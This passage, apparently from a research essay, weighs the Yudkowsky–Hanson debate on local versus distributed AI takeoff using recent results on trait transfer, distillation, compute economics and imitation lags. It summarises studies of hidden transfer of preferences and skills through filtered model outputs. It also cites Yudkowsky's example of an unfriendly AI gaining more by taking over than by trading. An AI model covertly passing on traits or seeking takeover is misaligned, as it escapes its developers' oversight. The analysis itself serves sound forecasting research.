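The overlap of this step with δ is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So if the student moves along δ at all, it moves towards the teacher's weights, and it can pick up the teacher's other traits as it does. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the weight at a given position plays a different role than it does in the teacher.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism inside the models. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction. That shift makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, because the shift helps it predict them, so it starts talking about cats too. In another model, the shift towards cats has different side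 effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues applied such shifts to OLMo, an openly published language model, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written when given the same traits. The shifts did improve predictions between two closely related OLMo models.

Preferences for owls and cats are very different from the knowledge that would matter in a takeoff. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. It then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the team removed anything to do with letters or spelling. A copy of the original model trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that could count letters, scored 9.5%, about the same as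 its 9.8% before training. Yet Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting problems.

Another Qwen model could learn from the traces that Qwen's training left in unrelated text, but Nemotron could not, even though it readily learned the skill from examples of the task. The team tested only one pair of companies' models on this task, so other pairs might do better. Even within one model family, the hidden traces carried only part of the skill. When the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or piece of a word accounted for 38% of the variation in that network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. Training on the text alone taught the student only the answer format.

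The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standing instructions it had seen in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with a starting rate of 8.9%. Nobody designed these models to exchange anything, so we can't infer from failures between them how well a purpose-built exchange would work.

### Different models still share a little

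The claim that subliminal learning needs a common base has turned out to be too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student's preference for the target animal with that of control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. A run counted as a success if the student ended with a stronger preference for the animal than every control.

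| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and different data | 37% | 2.5 |
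| One Pythia, one OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, transfer between different models happened more often than chance would explain, but it was much weaker than transfer within one model. The medians also overstate it because they leave out the unsuccessful runs. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after so much training that the student got worse at ordinary text.

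The Pythia rows are close to Yudkowsky's case of two AIs with identical source code. These models have the same architecture, yet starting from different random weights makes most of the hidden signal unreadable. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo (2026), reports a similar result. Training models on random numbers while skipping chosen ones changed which animal a model named as its favourite. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even when the models were made by the same recipe and differed only in their random starting points or data orders.

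A second experiment by Tang and colleagues gives Hanson more support. The student wrote ordinary text, the teacher supplied its own probabilities for every next token (a word or piece of a word), and the student adjusted its probabilities to match. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among the small Pythia models, students did not consistently benefit from having the same base as their teacher. But the teacher's probabilities include the one it gives to the word "bear", so they show some of the preference directly. When the team removed animal names from a related version of the test, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

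The exchange was possible because the models had a common vocabulary. Tang and colleagues used models with compatible tokenizers, and where the token lists differed, they compared probabilities only for tokens on both lists. The models could therefore learn from each other even if their internal languages were as different as Yudkowsky feared.

### Text as the common language

Text works as a shared standard even when the models' tokenizers differ. A developer can train a model on text from another system with a different design, which is how developers distill rivals' models. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text even after filtering.

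In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be easier for AI systems to share data and each redo the learning than to transfer what they had learned. He had in mind data such as stored chess games. A modern model can write worked solutions, explanations and programs that contain much of what it has learned, and any other language model can train on them. Yudkowsky was right that learned content would rarely move in its raw internal form between independently built systems. But his conclusion that the content would therefore stay local doesn't follow once systems can write down much of what they know.

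Distillation spreads capabilities more readily than know-how, though. A student model trained on another model's answers may perform nearly as well on similar problems, but it doesn't get the original model's training method or design unless someone writes those down too.

### How the two men's predictions hold up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner on trade in learned content and says his view on the spread of improvements looks entirely correct. It sides with Yudkowsky on Lenat's Cyc, which Hanson had thought promising. Overall, it judges that Hanson probably did a little better. The post says that by 2011 Yudkowsky had softened slightly on shared algorithms, because chess programs had gained from each other's techniques, but had kept his general position.

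The post seems right about improvements, but it gives Hanson too much credit on content because it mixes easy exchange within one family of models with exchange between systems that have nothing in common. In its other examples, such as adapting a language model to handle images, people do further training. The post concedes that humans, not the AIs themselves, were exchanging the content. This makes the examples a weaker test of what Yudkowsky had in mind, though they are good evidence that insights can spread before AIs can trade them.

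Hanson was right that content would matter, since developers train language models on a large fraction of what people have written. He was wrong to think that experts might have to enter it by hand. A transformer that reads unlabelled text is also fairly close to the method he called fantasy, unless text written by people doesn't count as raw data. A reader who reviewed the post pointed out that when people still disagree about how to score a prediction years after the event, it's a sign that the prediction was vague.

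Yudkowsky's central claim was that improvements don't transfer between AI systems with incompatible architectures. Architectures have since converged, and Hanson deserves credit for predicting this. The convergence doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which would matter again if architectures diverged.

### Human brains and the improvements

Yudkowsky also argued that even if he was wrong about trade between AIs, and AIs of many designs shared code and insights in a distributed takeoff, humans would still be like "a country that no one can invest in", because they couldn't adopt the new technology. Even a software copy of a human brain would be hard to improve, since the brain is undocumented and didn't evolve to be upgraded. He called the barrier for biological humans "essentially absolute".

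Yudkowsky didn't think ordinary trade would make up for this. Comparative advantage implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the gain has to outweigh the effort of dealing with each other. He thought that no fast mind would spend a subjective year explaining something to a human in return for a slow and probably wrong answer. For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, an eight-hour briefing would take 8,000 subjective hours, or about eleven months.

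That calculation overstates the burden on a system that can do other work between a person's replies, or write one explanation for thousands of readers. The answers would still need checking, and people would still make mistakes. He was surely right that nobody can install a better learning algorithm in a living brain, but people who run an AI project only need to install it in their AI. Their project keeps up if they understand the algorithm well enough to do that, and they may not need to understand much if their AI can do the installing. The argument is therefore about whether people would share in the gains of a takeoff, and we can learn little from it about how many projects would take part.

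### If AI systems redesign themselves in private

AI architectures converged while developers could read about each other's designs. Google's researchers published the transformer, and other companies adopted it and built tools for it. An AI that redesigns itself inside one company would have fewer reasons to stay compatible with what others use. It could write its own tools, and the company wouldn't need to hire people who already knew the standard ones. Rival systems would probably still share some features, because they would run on similar chips and train on much of the same human text. Nobody has yet observed how different a system that redesigns itself would become from standard designs.

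If AI projects' designs drifted apart, the main effect would be to make improvements to code and architecture harder to share. Exchanging raw learned content would get only a little harder, because it already works badly between separately trained models. While everyone uses transformers, a better transformer component is useful to everyone. If the leader has replaced the transformer with something else, a follower who learns of the leader's latest change may first have to learn about many earlier ones.

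Incompatibility would hurt the leader as well. Suppose the projects that share a standard together improve their algorithms by a factor s each year. A private system can adapt a fraction τ of those gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and adds a factor p of its own. It keeps pace if

p ≥ s^(1−τ)

Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly rate of s = 3 for language models. At that rate, a private system that can still adapt 90% of outside progress needs to add only about 1.12x a year to keep up. If it can adapt half, it needs 1.73x, and if its design is too unusual to adapt any, it has to match everyone else's 3x alone. Hanson expects unusual designs to lose for this reason. His argument stops applying if one project's AIs do more research than the rest of the world combined, because that project then loses little by diverging from other designs.

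Whether a follower can use a leader's insights also depends on how good the follower's own AIs are. When Yudkowsky described the barrier, he assumed that the buyers couldn't do AI theory. A follower a few months behind would presumably have AIs that can, and they could rebuild an insight for a different architecture once they had a description of it. Incompatible design would then only delay the follower, and the leader would need secrecy to keep the insight to itself for long.

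Sharing improvements would be much easier inside the leading project. If it runs thousands of copies of one model, all of them can use the same fine-tuning corrections, and developers can merge what different copies have learned. The copies would form something like Hanson's trading community, while outsiders would still face Yudkowsky's barrier. A follower that obtained the model's weights would overcome that barrier at once, but it would need a new copy after each redesign.

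## Trade in results and in inputs

Even a project whose designs no rival can adapt sells what its insight lets it make, and buys chips, electricity and other inputs from companies that had no part in the insight. Hanson expected such trade to spread the gains from a big innovation widely. The chance of a local takeoff depends on whether trade also helps rivals build the next system, and whether suppliers can hold the leader back.

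### Why firms sell access and not recipes

An insight is hard to sell because buyers don't know what it is worth until they have it, and once they have it they have no need to pay. Arrow (1962) called this a "fundamental paradox" in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Suppose a laboratory offers a rival a training method that cuts costs tenfold. The rival will want to know how the method works before paying for it, but once the laboratory explains, the rival can use it without paying. If the laboratory won't explain, the rival has to guess what the method is worth.

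Arrow suggested that a buyer in this position might pay the average value of past information of the same kind. In AI that price would be low, because most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The owner of an unusually deep insight would therefore be the most underpaid, and would have the most reason not to sell the insight.

Even a buyer who pays in full can end the seller's monopoly by copying the information at almost no cost and reselling it. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by being the only one to use the information. He thought this was wasteful and might not be very profitable, because other firms might use the information better. Patents help, but Arrow doubted that any law could turn something so intangible into secure property. A patent on a training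 method would be especially hard to enforce, because a rival can use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner can't see it.

Renting out a finished system mostly avoids the paradox. Customers can try the system on their own work, find out what it is worth to them and pay by use, while the seller keeps the method. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells largely in this way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with the company. Rivals can still learn something from the outputs they buy.

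### How much of the value innovators keep

Companies that sell an innovation usually keep very little of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. He treated an innovation as a cut in production costs, which raises profits to the extent that innovators keep the saving and lowers prices to the extent that they don't. Using data on productivity and profits in non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators initially keep about 7% of the saving. He judged that these extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year.

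A simplified calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an innovation is worth a constant amount every year, the innovator first keeps a fraction a of it, that fraction decays at rate δ, and the discount rate is r. The innovator's share of the total present value is

a · r / (r + δ)

With a = 0.07, δ = 0.20 and r = 0.09, this comes to 2.2%.

Most of the remaining 98% goes to customers through lower prices. They get it whether or not they understand how anyone made the product. The 20% decay is a different matter, since some of it presumably comes from competitors copying the innovation. If nobody ever caught up, so that δ = 0, the innovator in this calculation would keep 7% and everyone else would still get 93%. Benefits can therefore spread very widely while know-how stays where it is. (The 7% may itself be low partly because competitors sell substitutes, so a firm with no close competitor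 could keep more.)

A project that keeps only a small share of an insight's value could still gain a large lead. If an insight about intelligence were worth $10 trillion, 2.2% of that would be $220 billion, which would pay for a lot of research into the next one. The 2.2% figure is also an average over half a century of American business, so it is weak evidence about a single extraordinary innovation.

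### Choosing not to sell

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were withholding some of their models' capabilities from customers. Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Mathematicians can read the manuscripts and build on the results, but they can't give the model new problems or learn from the manuscripts how to train one like it.

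Preventing misuse is an obvious reason to limit cyber features, so these cases aren't good evidence that companies are hoarding capabilities to get ahead. Whatever the motive, though, a withheld model makes public comparisons misleading. Suppose a follower releases a model that matches the leader's some months after the leader released its own. If each company had held its model back for a while first, the true lag is

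true lag = lag between releases + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If a leader holds its model for six months before releasing it, and a follower holds its own for one month and releases it four months after the leader, the true lag is nine months. The manuscripts show that OpenAI had an unreleased model, but not how long it had been working or how far ahead it was outside mathematics, so they aren't enough to quantify the gap between internal and released models.

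Holding everything back would be expensive. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the computing spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. Anthropic describes its computing as one shared resource. If it had shut out every customer and given all of that computing to research, it would have had about 1.5 times as much for research and lost nearly all its income.

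A company with enough savings could still do this for a while. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's share offering could raise as much as $100 billion, which would cover its computing bill for more than five years at the rate of early 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At that rate, the money would last about a year. The need for revenue is therefore an obstacle to a long secret project, but only a minor one to a project expected to take six months.

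Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what a project with a large lead would want. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson hoped that firms with powerful new technology would seek profits for their shareholders and come to depend on each other, because each expected the others to do the same. A group that saw itself in a total war would share nothing, and he feared that talk of such a war could bring it about. Yudkowsky replied that the technology led to a winner-take-all contest by itself, without anyone having to make a special mistake. He imagined an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive advantage and would get 10 units of value from sharing technology and trading, but 1,000 from taking over the universe.

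These numbers are only an illustration, and they apply to an AI that has already won. Before then, a project that refuses to trade gives up income and suppliers that it may need to win. Hanson's argument is strongest at this earlier stage, and a leader would have less reason to trade as it came to need other people less.

### What a leader has to buy

Hanson listed interdependence among the factors that narrow the gap between competitors, because when one competitor wins, its suppliers gain too. He had argued the point at more length in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", and posted selections from it during the debate. Hanson thought that futurists expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that import almost nothing and factories that make everything on the spot, although nobody seems eager to try a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, which would be easier.

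Hanson thought people who envision a local takeoff make the same mistake. They assume that progress in one area of technology depends only on advances in that area, that a small group can keep producing those advances at will, and that this progress is enough to take over nearly everything. Hanson granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but he said that small groups that trade were too, and that they were still far ahead.

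Yudkowsky answered that sending information around the world costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer does its hard calculations on its own general-purpose and graphics chips rather than sending them to distant specialists. He admitted that the example proved nothing, but it does show that cheap transport need not lead to finer specialisation. He also observed that automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still perform the others, and much more once no step needs a person. Hanson replied that automation and local production are separate matters, since each group might automate one part of the work and ship its products to the others.

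The leading AI companies of 2026 are far from self-sufficient. They can't make their own chips from raw materials, and many of them buy from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts NVIDIA's net income for the quarter at $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, made its first operating profit in the April–June quarter, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion.

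The quarters and the measures of profit differ, but the contrast is large enough to support Hanson's claim that suppliers share in a winner's gains. Nvidia has suppliers too, and its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. The latest increase was mainly for memory chips.

Nobody learns how to train a better model from a chip company's profits, though. The chip trade affects the race mainly because the same supplier also sells to the followers. When Nvidia brings out a faster chip, every project that can pay for it gains, and the leader's insight gives the leader no special claim on the supply.

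AI companies also depend on people who will finance them years in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Estimates of its total spending commitments vary widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion and an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade. Another estimate comes from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The totals count different things, and Anthropic blacked out its own total in the public filing. According to Reuters, Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether it used the capacity or not. Its customers, who can leave at any time, have made no matching promise, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in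 compute*.

Power is harder to get quickly than software. A new data centre may need a grid connection, network upgrades and extra generation, so a project's growth can depend on utilities and regulators. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but upgrades such as power lines will still take time to build.

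### Suppliers that are also rivals

Hanson had in mind competitors that need inputs from each other, and Anthropic's relations with the large cloud companies fit this closely. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times. If Anthropic pulled ahead, Google would gain as a shareholder and supplier while its own models lost ground.

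Hanson expected firms that own large stakes in each other to share more information. Google's stake in Anthropic doesn't necessarily lead to more sharing, because a shareholder is entitled to part of the profit but not to the training recipe. Google can spend that money on its own research, which helps it keep up, but only as fast as spending produces progress.

A supplier that competes with its customer could also refuse to sell it more capacity. Contracts limit this while they last, and Anthropic spreads the risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. Owning them would make it less dependent on cloud companies, though it would still have to buy the chips.

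Governments can stop this trade altogether. Hanson counted legal barriers among the things that stop competitors from sharing inputs, and US export controls on advanced chips are a clear example. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter after October 2026. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that the company assumes none of it will come from data-centre computing in China, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* links this to the export restrictions.

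Chinese companies may also get chips from other makers, so Nvidia's forecast doesn't measure how many they have. But to the extent that the controls work, they widen the gap between countries and have little effect on the gap between two American companies, since both can still buy from Nvidia. They make it more likely that a takeoff would be confined to one country but involve several projects there.

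### Whether a software insight removes the need to buy

A better algorithm can let a project do more with the chips it already has. If the project's AIs could then do the rest of its research by thinking harder, it might stop needing its suppliers. If they also had to run many large experiments, the project would still need computation on a scale that few can afford. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats computation for experiments as a possible bottleneck, separate from the computation that runs AI researchers and the computation that trains the next model.

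Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace research computation. They combined the two into a single quantity of research effort:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computation available for research, L is the labour of people or of AIs that can do the same work, and γ sets the weight of each. The number that matters most is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computation. When it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour the project adds. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).)

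The table shows how research effort would change if a project suddenly had a thousand times as much labour but no more computation. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights (γ = ½).

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 0.89 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

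Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. A company that wants its research done cheaply will use more computation per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computation. The easier it is to replace one with the other, the more it will shift:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computation. They fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour appeared to replace computation easily.

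They then tried a second version. Larger models may need larger experiments, so they replaced K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models:

E = x·K/T

T is the computation used to train the company's models, and x accounts for how much smaller its experiments can be. If the company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

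The two versions use the same history but different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. Companies used much more computation per employee, which looks like replacing people with a cheaper input. The other uses the price of a full-scale experiment, which also depends on the size of the leading models, and those grew enormously. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the model becomes a hundred times larger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that this price rose faster than wages. Computation still took a growing share of spending. Companies that spend a larger share of their budget on something as it gets more expensive probably have trouble replacing it.

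Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation at every company, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second version also uses training computation to explain research computation per employee, even though they calculated research computation from training computation, so its close fit (an R² of 0.98) is less impressive than it looks.

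The first version has problems too. Its σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computation. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1. The ceiling could be very high, though, as the table shows.

They also point out that adding training computation to the equation changed σ a great deal, which shouldn't happen if the first version were correct. The objection is fair in principle, but it is much weaker here because they had calculated research computation from training computation, so training computation could absorb the effect of prices even if the first version were right.

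The choice between the versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. An AI that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would help them learn more, and would raise x as it improved. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is a reason to expect such predictions to be hard, at least for the insights that matter most. A general gain in efficiency doesn't help, because it improves the experiments and the leading model in the same proportion, so the same chips still run the same number of full-scale tests.

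The project may still need human staff as well as computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of computation and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. An insight that had only the first effect would leave the project waiting for its human staff. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so we can't use it to dismiss Whitfill and Wu's second result.

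Even if research needs large experiments, a leader might already own or rent enough chips. A company that buys capacity a year or more ahead can run a takeoff lasting a few months on what its suppliers have already delivered. The suppliers could stop the takeoff only by noticing it and cutting off the service. If the takeoff lasted two years, the company would have to buy more capacity from them.

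Hanson allowed for a case like this in "Total Tech Wars", though he was writing about emulations. He wrote that if one group suddenly made the last key breakthrough when computers were already cheap enough to run emulations for far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it saw fit. The leader therefore depends most on trade when chips are the scarce input and least when the insight is the last thing missing. Anthropic described itself in its 2026 filing as "compute-constrained", with more demand from customers than it could serve. Chips were scarce for the methods it had then, but with a much more efficient method, the same chips could be more than it needed.

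## Imitation and independent rediscovery

A project that sells only access to its system can still lose its lead if a rival works out how to build something similar. The rival might study the product and copy what it can, or it might discover the same idea independently.

### How long imitation takes in ordinary industries

In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of imitation, which Mansfield later summarised in *R&D and Innovation* (1984). They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about the legal imitation of 48 new products. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost covers everything from the imitator's own research to its factory equipment and first marketing. About 60% of the patented products had imitators within four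 years.

These imitators saved only about a third of the cost, whereas Arrow treated information as something a buyer can copy for almost nothing. Arrow may be right about the information itself, but the small saving fits Hanson's view that an idea needs a lot of matching work before it is useful.

The 70% figure counts from the day the imitator starts work, so the total lag also depends on how soon the imitator starts. In a 1985 paper, Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms on how fast their information leaked. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process, and within about a year they knew in detail how a new one worked.

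Suppose a leader takes D months from the decision to the launch, and a follower starts s months after that decision and needs 0.7D. The follower then launches

s + 0.7D − D = s − 0.3D

months after the leader. If D is 40 and the follower starts when it hears of the decision, at 15 months, it launches only 3 months behind. If it waits until a year after the launch, when it knows how the product works, it is 40 months behind. This combines averages from different samples, and an early starter has no finished product to study, so 3 months is probably too optimistic. But the follower's starting date clearly matters more here than the 30% it saves by imitating.

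These leaks don't seem to have become much faster since the 1980s. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) used a 2014 survey of 423 Belgian firms that do research. Important research decisions had leaked to competitors at 65% of the firms, and 46% had seen their products or processes imitated in the previous ten years. Leaks took about 15 months on average, and imitation came about 19 months after a product reached the market. Only 82 firms estimated the time to a leak and 97 the time to imitation, and firms in test interviews had found the question about speed hard to answer.

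An AI training method is a process, so rivals can't take it apart as they could a product. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked American research executives how long a firm in their industry would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table shows how many industries had a median answer in each range.

| Time needed | Major process, patented | Major process, unpatented | Typical process, unpatented |
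|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 4 | 20 | 66 |
| 1 to 3 years | 72 | 84 | 47 |
| 3 to 5 years | 37 | 17 | 6 |
| Over 5 years | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Not possible in time to matter | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A secret insight about training would count as a major unpatented process. In 107 of the 129 industries, duplicating one takes more than a year or can't be done in time. That would be far too slow to keep up with a takeoff lasting months. But the executives were describing industries such as steel, drugs and machine tools, where a follower may have to build a factory.

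Fully absorbing an idea can take longer still. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast ideas spread, and found a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the follower has done further work and written it up, so these figures overstate the time it takes to learn of an idea.

### Why it helps to know that something works

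Executives surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing it or taking the product apart. Independent research can still involve learning from a rival, because a firm that knows its rival has succeeded can aim its own research much better.

Suppose a laboratory is testing 100 equally plausible ways to solve a problem, one at a time, and only one of them works. It will need 50.5 tests on average to find it. If a rival's success shows that the answer is among a particular ten, the average falls to 5.5, so the laboratory avoids about nine-tenths of the search even though it hasn't learned the rival's method.

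A visible success also changes which projects get funded. Suppose a project would be worth five times its cost if it succeeded. With a 10% chance of success, its expected value is half its cost, and a sensible company turns it down. If a competitor's success raises the chance to 80%, the expected value rises to four times the cost. Several companies may make this calculation in the same week.

The more followers there are, the sooner one of them is likely to catch up. Suppose each follower has a constant chance of success every month and would need T months on average. If m followers work independently, the first succeeds after an average of T/m months. With four followers and T = 24, that is 6 months. The last of the four takes 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 50 months, on average. One rival might therefore match the leader within half a year while other capable rivals remain years behind.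 In the survey by Levin and colleagues, the typical industry had three to five firms that could duplicate a major innovation.

### Multiple discovery and the secret at GCHQ

Sometimes people make a discovery without knowing that someone else already has. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had examined 264 cases with Elinor Barber, argued that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries that seem to be one person's work often turn out to have been made by others too. He thought that once a field has the necessary knowledge and enough people working on a problem, somebody will solve it, and removing any one scientist only delays the solution.

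A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. It also groups discoveries that were made again within days with ones that were made again decades later, and that difference is crucial for a local takeoff.

Public-key cryptography is a better test because its first discoverers kept it secret. It lets two people exchange private messages without first agreeing on a secret key. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in early 1974. GCHQ did not make the work public until December 1997.

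Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States without access to any of this, published the general idea in November 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same system as Cocks, now called RSA. GCHQ kept its work secret for almost 28 years, but it had the general idea to itself for less than seven. It had Cocks's method to itself for about three and a half years, and Williamson's for a little under three.

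Cocks's case also shows that knowing a solution should exist can help, though it doesn't always make the search quick. He solved the problem in an evening after a colleague told him about Ellis's idea, but other mathematicians at GCHQ had known of the idea for more than three years without finding a solution.

GCHQ lost its monopoly without any leak, as Merton would have expected, but the case also supports Yudkowsky, because a lead of three to seven years would outlast almost any takeoff that he or Hanson discussed. However, few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands of researchers now work on language models. GCHQ also did little with its head start, partly because the calculations were too demanding for the computers of the time.

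### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates, from results on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, although R1 did not fully catch up.

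OpenAI had disclosed its general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful outputs) to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in this training and with the time o1 spent thinking about each problem. Competitors could see from the graphs that the approach worked and that using more computation would help. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

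Outsiders had to infer the rest, and many guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible solutions or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well for it. It succeeded with a simpler method, giving its model problems with answers that a program could check and rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The score of an early version, called R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

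DeepSeek had some of what it needed to build a reasoning model before o1 was released. In February 2024, seven months before o1's release, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. It also had a strong base model and enough computing power to run the experiments. It released its first public reasoning model, a preview of R1, in November 2024, ten weeks after o1.

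In the same week as R1, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5. Moonshot had also used reinforcement learning without a tree search or a model that graded each step. This looks like one of Merton's multiple discoveries, but both companies had seen OpenAI's graphs, and they might not have found the method as quickly if OpenAI had kept quiet.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its web data might have contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Copied text could have improved R1 without being the source of its training method. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning from the product.

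### What distillation passes on

To distill a rival's model, a follower sends it many prompts x, collects its answers y, and adjusts the student model's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −average of log p(y | x, θ)

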